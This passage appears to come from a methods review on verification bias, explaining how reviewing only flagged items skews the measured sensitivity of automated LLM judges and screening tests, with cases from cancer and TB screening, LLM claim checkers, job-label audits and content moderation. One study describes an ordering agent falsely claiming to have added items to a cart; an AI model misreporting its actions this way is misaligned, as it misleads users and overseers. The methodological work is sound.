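When only the items flagged by the old judge have been reviewed, the old judge's measured recall is 100% by construction, and the new judge cannot exceed that. The 70 faults that only the new judge found count as false alarms, which lowers its measured precision by seven points. A perfect judge would flag all 500 faults and nothing else, but its measured precision would be 80% because the archive contains only 400 of them.

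The last two rows are biased, but their ratio gives the right comparison. The new judge flagged 90.0% of the faults that the old one caught, and the old judge flagged 83.7% of those that the new one caught. Dividing 90.0 by 83.7 gives 1.075, the true ratio of the new judge's sensitivity to the old judge's. This works because the share of faults that both judges catch equals the old judge's sensitivity times 90.0%, and also equals the new judge's sensitivity times 83.7%.

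Van de Ven and colleagues use this identity for a design that Alonzo and Kittelson (2006) introduced in *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests*. Researchers randomly assign each person to one of two tests, and only those who test positive take the other test and the definitive examination. The original estimator can be wrong if the people who turn up for one test are more likely to be ill than those who turn up for the other. This was a risk in IMPROVE, a cervical screening trial in which women were more likely to withdraw if a clinician was to take the sample than if they could take it themselves. The ratio of the two shares avoids the problem because each share describes only people with confirmed disease. Running two automated judges on every item usually costs little, but the design could save money when comparing two groups of crowd workers.

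### Scores below the review threshold

The cancellation also depends on the threshold that triggers review. In *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009) modelled trials that compare two scored tests and use the shortcut described earlier, counting people who never have the definitive examination as healthy.

At any cut-off equal to or above the review threshold, expert review confirms every true positive, so the ratio of the two tests' sensitivities is correct. Below the threshold, some people whom a test would flag never get expert review, which biases the comparison. The area under the ROC curve combines all the cut-offs, so it includes this bias. Glueck and colleagues found that the worse test can have the larger observed area, and named the problem "paired screening trial bias".

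Ringham and colleagues developed a correction for this bias that assumes scores follow a normal distribution. They measure the "wrong rejection fraction", the chance that a trial reports a significant difference in favour of the worse test. The correction reduced wrong decisions in some simulated trials but not all. A team can avoid the bias by comparing its judges only at the thresholds that sent answers to the experts, or at stricter ones.

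### Three tests for prostate cancer

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes the IP1-PROSTAGRAM study, in which 403 men had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA blood test. Doctors advised a biopsy, the definitive examination, for any man with at least one positive result. A total of 166 men had a biopsy, and 16 of them had clinically significant cancer.

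Day and colleagues extended the Begg–Greenes correction by treating each of the eight possible combinations of results as a separate group.

| Test | Cancers flagged, of 16 | Sensitivity, biopsied men | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, biopsied men | Specificity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MRI** | 14 | 87.5% | 87.9% | 50.7% | 78.9% |
| **Ultrasound** | 9 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 49.3% | 78.0% |
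| **PSA** | 6 | 37.5% | 36.4% | 80.7% | 91.6% |

The correction raised specificity sharply but hardly changed sensitivity. The small change in sensitivity is weak evidence of how many cancers all three tests missed. Only one of the 221 men who were negative on all three had a biopsy, and he had it because a computer program had marked something on his MRI scan. He had no significant cancer, so the correction assigns none to the other 220. If he had had significant cancer, the corrected sensitivity of MRI would have been about 7%.

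The comparison between tests is much more robust. If 2% of those 221 men had cancer, sensitivity would fall to about 71% for MRI and 29% for PSA, but MRI would still find 2.4 times as many cancers as PSA. Even this ratio is imprecise, because it is based on only 16 cancers.

If doctors had followed the traditional practice of using PSA alone to decide who needed a biopsy, they would have found only six of the 16 cancers, and PSA's measured sensitivity would have been 100%. MRI found at least eight cancers that PSA missed, and the investigators would have counted them all as false alarms.

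### AI as the second reader in NHS breast screening

A study for the British National Health Service (NHS) shows how much a comparison between a new check and an established one can change with longer follow-up. In NHS breast screening, two people read each mammogram. Some cases then go to arbitration, where further readers decide whether to recall the woman for examination. One of the two centres in the study arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader flagged.

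Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, analysed 45,602 of 50,000 women selected from past screening records. The human arm used the two original readers' decisions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader with a tool from Google. For the study, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases. The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round.

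| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Human arm, before arbitration | AI arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after arbitration | AI arm, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the original screen** | 352 | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| **Between screens** | 136 | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| **At the next screen** | 235 | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| **All** | 723 | 55.7% | 65.4% | 48.0% | 49.2% |

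The human readers' 100% in the first row is guaranteed, because every cancer found at the original screen was flagged by at least one of them. The AI arm could at best match it. If the study had counted only these cancers, the AI tool would have looked slightly worse than the reader it replaced. With the later cancers included, the AI arm was almost ten percentage points ahead before arbitration.

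The human arm's figure fell to 92.6% because the study's arbitrators judged its cases again without knowing the original outcome. They would have cleared about 26 of the 352 women whose cancers the programme had found. Re-arbitrating both arms was therefore fairer than comparing the AI arm with the historical decisions.

The overall sensitivities of 48.0% and 49.2% look low because many of the later cancers may have been invisible or absent at the original screen. The 1.2-point difference had a confidence interval from −0.7 to 3.2. This met the study's aim of showing that the AI arm was no more than five points worse, but it did not show that the AI arm was better.

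Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI arm's lead. The arbitrators overruled the AI tool on 93 women who had cancer, including 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers appeared at the next screen. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 women without cancer. So about 4% of the women in these overruled cases had cancer, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. A programme that treated the arbitrators' verdict as truth would have recorded all 93 as false alarms by the tool.

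Some of those 93 flags were right only by luck. Experts had marked the site of the cancer for 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the tool had marked only the wrong place. The tool flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but 16% and 15% if a flag counts only when the mark is in the right place. The tool's lead before arbitration therefore overstates how many cancers it had located, although counting only the cancers found at the original screen would have hidden that lead entirely.

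Long follow-up can also settle whether flags that only the newer check raised were false alarms. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both placed in the riskiest 5% but that both radiologists had scored as normal. They classed the mammograms as AI false positives only if two later screening rounds were negative and no interval cancer appeared, over a follow-up of up to six years. Although nobody took a biopsy, years without a cancer are better evidence of a false alarm than one radiologist's disagreement with the AI.

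### Comparing detection rates between groups

The ratio also works when two groups of people each take one test, but van de Ven and colleagues note that the disease must be equally common in both groups. This condition matters in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without.

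The study was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and they could already see which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some used the AI viewer for the normal ones and other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of 8%. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the examinations to adjust for the reader and the AI's prediction. This adjustment accounts for more than half of the reported increase, although the result was stable in several alternative analyses.

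The ratio of detected cancers is also not the same as the ratio of missed ones. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women in PRAIM, 0.6 was in situ. Invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, with a confidence interval from a 4.3% fall to a 21.3% rise. Nicholas Day's objection to counting slow-growing tumours as successes applies here too, and in the MASAI trial the extra detections far outnumbered the fall in interval cancers. PRAIM's published results do not include an interval cancer rate, and Eisemann and colleagues expected the effect to become clear only after two to three years of follow-up.

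PRAIM also left some disagreements between radiologists and the AI unresolved. When a radiologist considered an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

### Replacing an automated judge

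If experts have already labelled only the answers that the old judge flagged, testing a new judge on those answers favors one that resembles the old judge. A team comparing several candidates this way would tend to choose the one that catches the same faults and reject one that finds faults the old judge missed.

A fairer test is to run the candidate alongside the old judge and send the experts the answers that only the candidate flags. In the running example, this takes 385 reviews beyond the ordinary queue. If that is too many, the team can review a random 100 of them and multiply the number of faults found by 3.85. They would find about 18 faults, which gives an estimate close to the total of 70.

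Labels from a random sample of passed answers are also useful, because neither judge chose the answers. The earlier sample of 365 answers that the old judge passed contains four faults on average. If the new judge flags three of these, its estimated sensitivity is (360 + 75)/500, or 87%. If it flags only one, the estimate is 77%, below the old judge's 80%. A single small sample can therefore rank the judges wrongly. Reviewing the 385 disagreements gives the exact ratio for this batch, but only the random sample gives information about the faults both judges missed.

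After the switch, the bias reverses. If experts now see only what the new judge flags, nobody finds the 40 faults that only the old judge would have caught. A team has to keep the old judge running in the background to find out whether it made the right choice.

### Training the new judge on old labels

Training also risks teaching the new judge the old one's mistakes. If the team counts every passed answer as sound, it mislabels 100 faulty answers. These are only 1.1% of the passed answers but a fifth of all the faults, and they are the ones the team most needs the new judge to recognise.

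Training only on escalated answers avoids those wrong labels but can teach a model patterns that hold only in the queue, as happened with the electrocardiogram models described earlier. More data would not solve this. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, even scores with no estimation error were misleading when applied to untested patients. Reviewing a random sample of passed answers, and weighting each by its chance of selection, would add examples from outside the queue to the training set.

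Similar problems arise when the team puts old labels in a language model's prompt instead of training on them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested models that saw similar past cases before deciding a new one. When a random 25% of the stored decisions were wrong, the labels shown shifted the new decisions by an estimated 15.7 percentage points. Having another model decide the past cases again reduced the shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, but the uncertainty ranges included no reduction. An old judge's log would normally contain fewer errors, but they would not be random, since similar faults may all carry the same wrong label.

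The balance of the examples also matters. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose examples mostly showed acceptable answers accepted 86.0% and 83.0% of answers on two test sets, 29.5 and 19.5 points more than human graders did. Examples skewed equally far towards rejection had almost no such effect. In the running example, if the team counted all passed answers as sound, 96% of the log would carry that label. Examples drawn at random from it could then make the new judge too lenient and lead to more misses.

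The rule for choosing which items experts label also affects what the next judge can learn. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) splits a judge's uncertainty into a part that more labels can reduce and a part that comes from real disagreement among experts, which more labels cannot reduce. On sentence pairs that many people had labelled, sending experts the items with the most estimated reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking items by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels did equally well. This simpler rule could suit a team that replaces its judge often, because it spreads expert labels beyond the answers the current judge flags.

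## What has been measured in AI review pipelines

Very few published studies have had people check the items that the first tier of an AI pipeline passed. Recent studies cover literature searches, medical answers, chemical data, a food-ordering agent, job advertisements and social media. None measured a full cascade from an automated judge through crowd workers to experts. In most, people read no more than a few hundred passed items. In some, they read none, and the researchers relied on an assumption about those items instead.

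### When nobody reads the passed items

Literature reviewers screen papers by title and abstract, then read the full text of those they keep. A kept paper corresponds to a flagged item, and a miss is a relevant paper that the screener excludes. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared nine ways of screening 1,131 records for a review of how people interpret one another's gaze. The lead researcher screened all the records, four student assistants split them among themselves, and language models screened the full set in seven runs.

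Figalová and colleagues used four of the nine workflows to decide which papers went forward. They looked for the full text of the 922 papers that at least one of the four had kept, obtained 859 and judged 316 of them eligible for the review. Nobody assessed the 209 records that all four workflows had excluded. They call this gap "a form of partial verification bias" and describe their recall figures as "operational", meaning the figures apply only to the eligible papers they found.

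The last column below shows recall if 5% of the 209, or about ten, were eligible.

| Workflow | Records kept | Recall among the 316 | Recall if ten more were eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead researcher** | 42% | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| **Four assistants** | 45% | 82.3% | 79.8% |
| **GPT-5.4, about 100 records at a time** | 44% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| **Gemini 3, about 100 records at a time** | 63% | 77.2% | 74.8% |
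| **Gemini 3.1, about 100 records at a time** | 57% | 83.9% | 81.3%–84.4% |

The first four workflows chose the papers, so each missed all ten by definition. Gemini 3.1 played no part in the choice and might have kept some of the ten, so its last figure is a range. The drop is small because a record disappeared only if all four workflows excluded it. If 20% of the 209 were eligible, the lead researcher's recall would be 73%.

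There is only weak evidence about the real share of the 209 that was eligible. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of them, and when the researchers reread those titles and abstracts, they ruled out 11 but could not rule out the other two. Nobody rechecked the remaining 196. Capture–recapture gives a rough estimate. Of the 310 eligible papers that the lead researcher or the assistants kept, both kept 212, only the lead researcher kept 50, and only the assistants kept 48. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 11. The team knows of six such papers, which leaves about five, or 2.5% of the 209. The number is probably higher if people tend to overlook the same papers. If the team had read 60 of the 209 at random and found none eligible, the upper limit on the share would have been about 5%.

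The lead researcher's recall may be overstated for another reason. The lead researcher judged all 859 full texts without seeing the earlier decisions, but had made one set of them. Seven eligible papers were each kept by only one of the nine workflows, and in six cases that was the lead researcher's. That may reflect expertise, or one person applying the same reading of the criteria twice. The lead researcher had also removed 4,160 records by title alone before the comparison began. If 0.5% of those were eligible, the review lost about 21 more papers.

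AI screening of chest X-rays for tuberculosis has the same gap on a larger scale. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,835 people screened in Uganda. Software scored each X-ray from 0 to 1, and for most of the study, staff asked for sputum only from people who scored at least 0.1. The 43,886 people who scored lower, 83% of the total, had no sputum test, so Sung and colleagues calculated accuracy under different assumptions about how many of these people would have tested positive.

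| Assumed share positive among scores below 0.1 | Sensitivity, threshold 0.1 | Sensitivity, threshold 0.5 | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 89.9% | 79.1% | 0.92 |
| **0.3%** | 74.5% | 65.6% | 0.83 |

Raising the assumed prevalence of tuberculosis among low scorers from 0.1% to 0.3% lowers estimated sensitivity by about 15 percentage points. The lower figure comes from a Ugandan study that tested everyone's sputum, and the higher one is the estimated national prevalence. People with nearly normal X-rays should have less tuberculosis than the average person, so 0.3% is probably pessimistic, although the programme worked partly in areas thought to have a lot of the disease. Testing sputum from 3,000 randomly chosen low scorers would find about three positives if the prevalence were 0.1% and nine if it were 0.3%. This would have been a large but possible addition to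 the 7,219 valid tests the study analysed.

Some programmes test a few people with low scores because they have symptoms. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes this rule in Manila. Testing these people finds additional patients, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of tuberculosis among all low scorers, just as user complaints don't give a fair estimate of a judge's misses. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of such screening, recommends testing either everyone or a random sample of the people the software clears, with appropriate weights. It also warns that the sputum test is an imperfect gold standard. In one study of people who lived with a tuberculosis patient, a single routine sample found only seven of 23 cases.

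### Small samples of accepted output

A few studies of language-model pipelines sampled the accepted items. The most informative is *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). In that study, one model answered 160 cardiology questions, and a cheaper one split each answer into claims and checked them against European treatment guidelines. Across four search set-ups and three runs, the checker flagged 606 claims and accepted 14,274.

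Masimov and colleagues audited all 606 flagged claims and found that 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. A stronger model then rechecked 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A doctor who could not see either model's verdict read all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289. The doctor found that three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong. After weighting, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

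An error rate of 3.2% among the 14,274 accepted claims implies about 452 errors, more than the 284 the checker caught. The checker's sensitivity is therefore about 39%, with a range of 23% to 75% based on the interval for the error rate. The true uncertainty is larger because the same claims recur across set-ups and runs, and only 160 of the 606 flagged claims are distinct. The standard also differed slightly between the groups, since the doctor judged accepted claims on clinical correctness while the audit compared flagged claims with the guideline text. All five errors the doctor found were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

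Weighting also lowers the estimated share of errors that the second model disputed. It disputed three of the five errors in the sample, but disputed claims made up only 4% of accepted claims, so they account for about a third of the estimated errors. Escalating only disputed claims would miss the other two thirds. A stricter rule might catch more, because the stronger model had marked one of the two undisputed errors as impossible to verify.

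Other samples contained no misses, a result that is easy to overinterpret. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) used a language-model judge and a rule-based grader to check data extracted from chemistry papers. People reviewed all 63 test-set records that either grader had flagged and a random 49 that both had accepted. All 49 were correct, and the paper uses this result to help justify letting the judge audit a much larger dataset. By the rule of three, up to 6% of the jointly accepted records could still be wrong.

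*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether answers are faithful to their source documents, reports its result more cautiously. Reviewers found no missed errors in 31 answers that the judges had passed, and the paper gives about 10% as the upper limit on the rate of such errors. It also describes the review as a way to understand the judges' behaviour, not to estimate how often errors occur.

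*RARE* (2026) reports misses by two language-model filters that remove unsuitable material while researchers build a test for search systems. People checked 120 rejected and 120 accepted items for each filter. They found that one filter had accepted eight unsuitable items and the other had accepted 12. The paper gives recall of 89.6% and 83.6%, but these figures hold only if each filter rejects about half of the items it screens. If the filters accepted three items for every one they rejected, recall would be 74% and 63%. The paper also describes the 20 misses as 4.2% of all 480 checked items, but they are 8.3% of the 240 accepted items.

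| Pipeline | Accepted items reviewed | Misses found | Share of accepted items that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cardiology claims** | 100 | 5 | 3.2% after weighting (0.7%–6.7%) |
| **Chemical records** | 49 | 0 | Up to 6% |
| **Answers based on documents** | 31 | 0 | Up to 10% |
| **Test-building filters** | 240 | 20 | 6.7% and 10.0% |

### A gate that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's product, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate decides whether each test conversation passes, and it failed none in a batch of 100. A person who read the full transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as the agent falsely claiming to have added items to the cart, or not placing an order after the customer had confirmed it.

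The zero came from how the company built the gate. A language-model judge scored every conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the gate did not use those scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 220. Of those notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge had no category for such problems and scored 113 of them as brand-voice faults.

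The result is therefore evidence about how one company set up its pipeline, and only weak evidence about how well language models detect faults. The judge's notes might have caught many defects, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the notes were right. The judge wrote a note in 57% of conversations. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). Unless the two sets of conversations differ a lot, many of the notes were probably false alarms.

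The numbers are small and count different things. The 23 are defects, so they don't give the share of the 100 conversations that went wrong. In an earlier batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring types of problem (22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%). The title's "one in five" pools such types over several batches. A program generated the conversations and favoured complicated situations, such as cancellations and long discussions of dietary needs. The gate is worst at catching the faults these situations produce, so it would probably catch a larger share of the faults in real orders.

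Zhang and colleagues also show why a standard correction fails here. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive. Sound items that a check wrongly flags raise the flagged share, and misses lower it. Allowing for both gives:

**True fault rate = (flagged share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

In the running example, the judge flags 8.75% of answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives 0.0375/0.75 = 5%, which is the true fault rate. If a useful check flags nothing in a sample, the numerator is Sp − 1, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the real number of faults. A gate that never flags anything has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

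The correction can help when a check flags at least some items, but only if someone has measured the check's sensitivity by reviewing items it passed. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a gate that flags 10% of conversations and catches about a fifth of the faults, which implies that 29% to 56% of conversations are faulty. They present this only as an order of magnitude, because they had not measured specificity and their "fifth" is a share of problem types, not of faulty conversations.

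### Misses that distort a later analysis

When AI labels are used in other calculations, the kind of items a model misses can matter more than how many it misses. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to identify fully remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings, then compared the pay of remote and other jobs. The benchmark was a separate field in which employers had marked remote jobs.

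Farahat audited 650 postings. To choose them, Farahat divided the full set of postings into ten groups by how likely the model was to label them remote, given their industry, seniority and type of contract. The audit sampled postings with and without the remote label from every group, and after a first round it concentrated on where errors affected the result most. The calculation weighted each posting to account for its chance of selection. A language model and a person coded the postings by a written rule, without seeing the salaries, and then settled their disagreements.

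The model was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a job remote, so an ordinary check of flagged items would have approved it. But it labelled only 6.9% of postings remote, and the audit put the true share at 12.7% to 14.1%, so it caught roughly half of the remote jobs. The remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. Farahat's explanation is that the model recognised short postings that announced remote work at the top and missed long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs.

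To separate the effects of the two kinds of error, Farahat removed each from the model's labels in turn, treating the employers' field as correct. The table gives the results as percentages, converted from logarithms.

| Labels used | Estimated extra pay for remote jobs |
|---|---|
| **Employers' field** | 16.2% |
| **Model's labels** | 9.0% |
| **Model's labels without the false alarms** | 8.0% |
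| **Model's labels without the misses** | 16.5% |
| **Same number of misses, chosen at random** | 13.7% |

Removing the misses eliminated the error, but removing the false alarms did not help. Random misses would have caused only about a third as much error. Labelling more postings with the same model would not reduce the error.

After Farahat corrected the labels with the audit, the estimated pay difference was about 15%. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%, which includes the uncorrected 9%, so the audit alone does not prove that the labels were biased. Stronger evidence of bias is that the corrected figure is close to the employers' benchmark, which the correction did not use. That benchmark also has errors. According to the text of the postings, 86% of the model's apparent false alarms were remote jobs that the employer had not marked.

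Most of the reading went into checking for remote jobs that had been missed. About 28,500 postings had neither a remote label nor a keyword suggesting remote work. The audit covered 336 of them and found no remote jobs, which limits the remote share of that group to 0.9%, or about 250 jobs. This limit depends on the readers being right. The human reader did not read every posting, but checked a random 38 of those the language model had called on-site or uninformative and overturned no decision that mattered.

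Farahat contrasts this design with an earlier study of remote work by Battaglia and colleagues. They drew 1,000 postings at random but read only the 26 that a classifier had labelled remote, and nine of those labels were wrong. Their audit could measure false alarms but not misses, because nobody read the other 974. Farahat does not claim that misses always do more damage. False alarms usually do more when errors are random and the thing being labelled is rare, and a team has to read some items the classifier did not flag to learn which kind of error matters more.

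### Content moderation and the proactive rate

Social media companies had a version of this problem before language models were commonly used as judges. Several published a "proactive rate", the share of the posts they acted on that their own systems had found before any user reported them. In October 2021, Facebook put its rate for hate speech at more than 97%. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* described this as the share of content "deemed hateful or dangerous" that AI removed. Because the rate counts only content deemed hateful, it leaves out hateful posts that neither the software nor a user noticed.

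Suppose a site carries 1,000 hateful posts. Its software removes 39, and moderators remove one more after a complaint. The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the software caught, is 39/40, or 97.5%, even though 96% of the hateful posts stay up. The proactive rate resembles apparent sensitivity because a post the software missed is counted only if a user reports it.

Facebook's internal estimates had been very different. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* includes part of a *Wall Street Journal* report based on leaked documents. In a mid-2019 note, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the rules. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for all content that violated the policy on violence and incitement. Gizmodo reported that Frances Haugen,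 the former product manager who supplied the documents, told a Senate subcommittee that the systems caught "a very tiny minority" of offensive material. Her testimony echoed the same figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

Both sets of numbers can be true. The 97% is a share of the posts Facebook found, while the 3% to 5% is a share of an estimate of all views of hate speech. The internal figures also cover only removal, and Facebook responded that it had other tools for reducing how many people saw such posts. The company preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that go to hate speech. It put this at five views in 10,000, according to PhoneArena, and said that prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Prevalence describes what users see, so a site can have low prevalence because its users post little hate speech, even if its software catches hardly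 any of it.

Measuring prevalence fairly requires a sample that the enforcement software does not control. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It draws a random sample of the content that users saw, and an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the enforcement models. A small constant added to the score gives even the items with the lowest scores some chance of selection.

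Inverse probability weighting then corrects for this preference, so the enforcement models affect how precise the estimate is but not which violations can count. In three policy areas, using the scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as sampling by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but its confidence interval became 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the scores also widened the interval, which was almost three times as wide when the sampling rule used the fourth power of the score instead of the score itself.

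A language model labels the sampled items, so the estimate still contains its errors, which matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable content as violating. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure, because the model flags more acceptable views than violating ones. Pinterest sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers to estimate both error rates. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when false alarms become large relative to the measured prevalence.

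Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a reason for caution when estimating misses from complaints alone. Outsiders can check the method through the published simulations, but they cannot check the results because Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential. Prevalence also does not measure the sensitivity of the enforcement models, because the views that a removal prevents never occur and so cannot be sampled.
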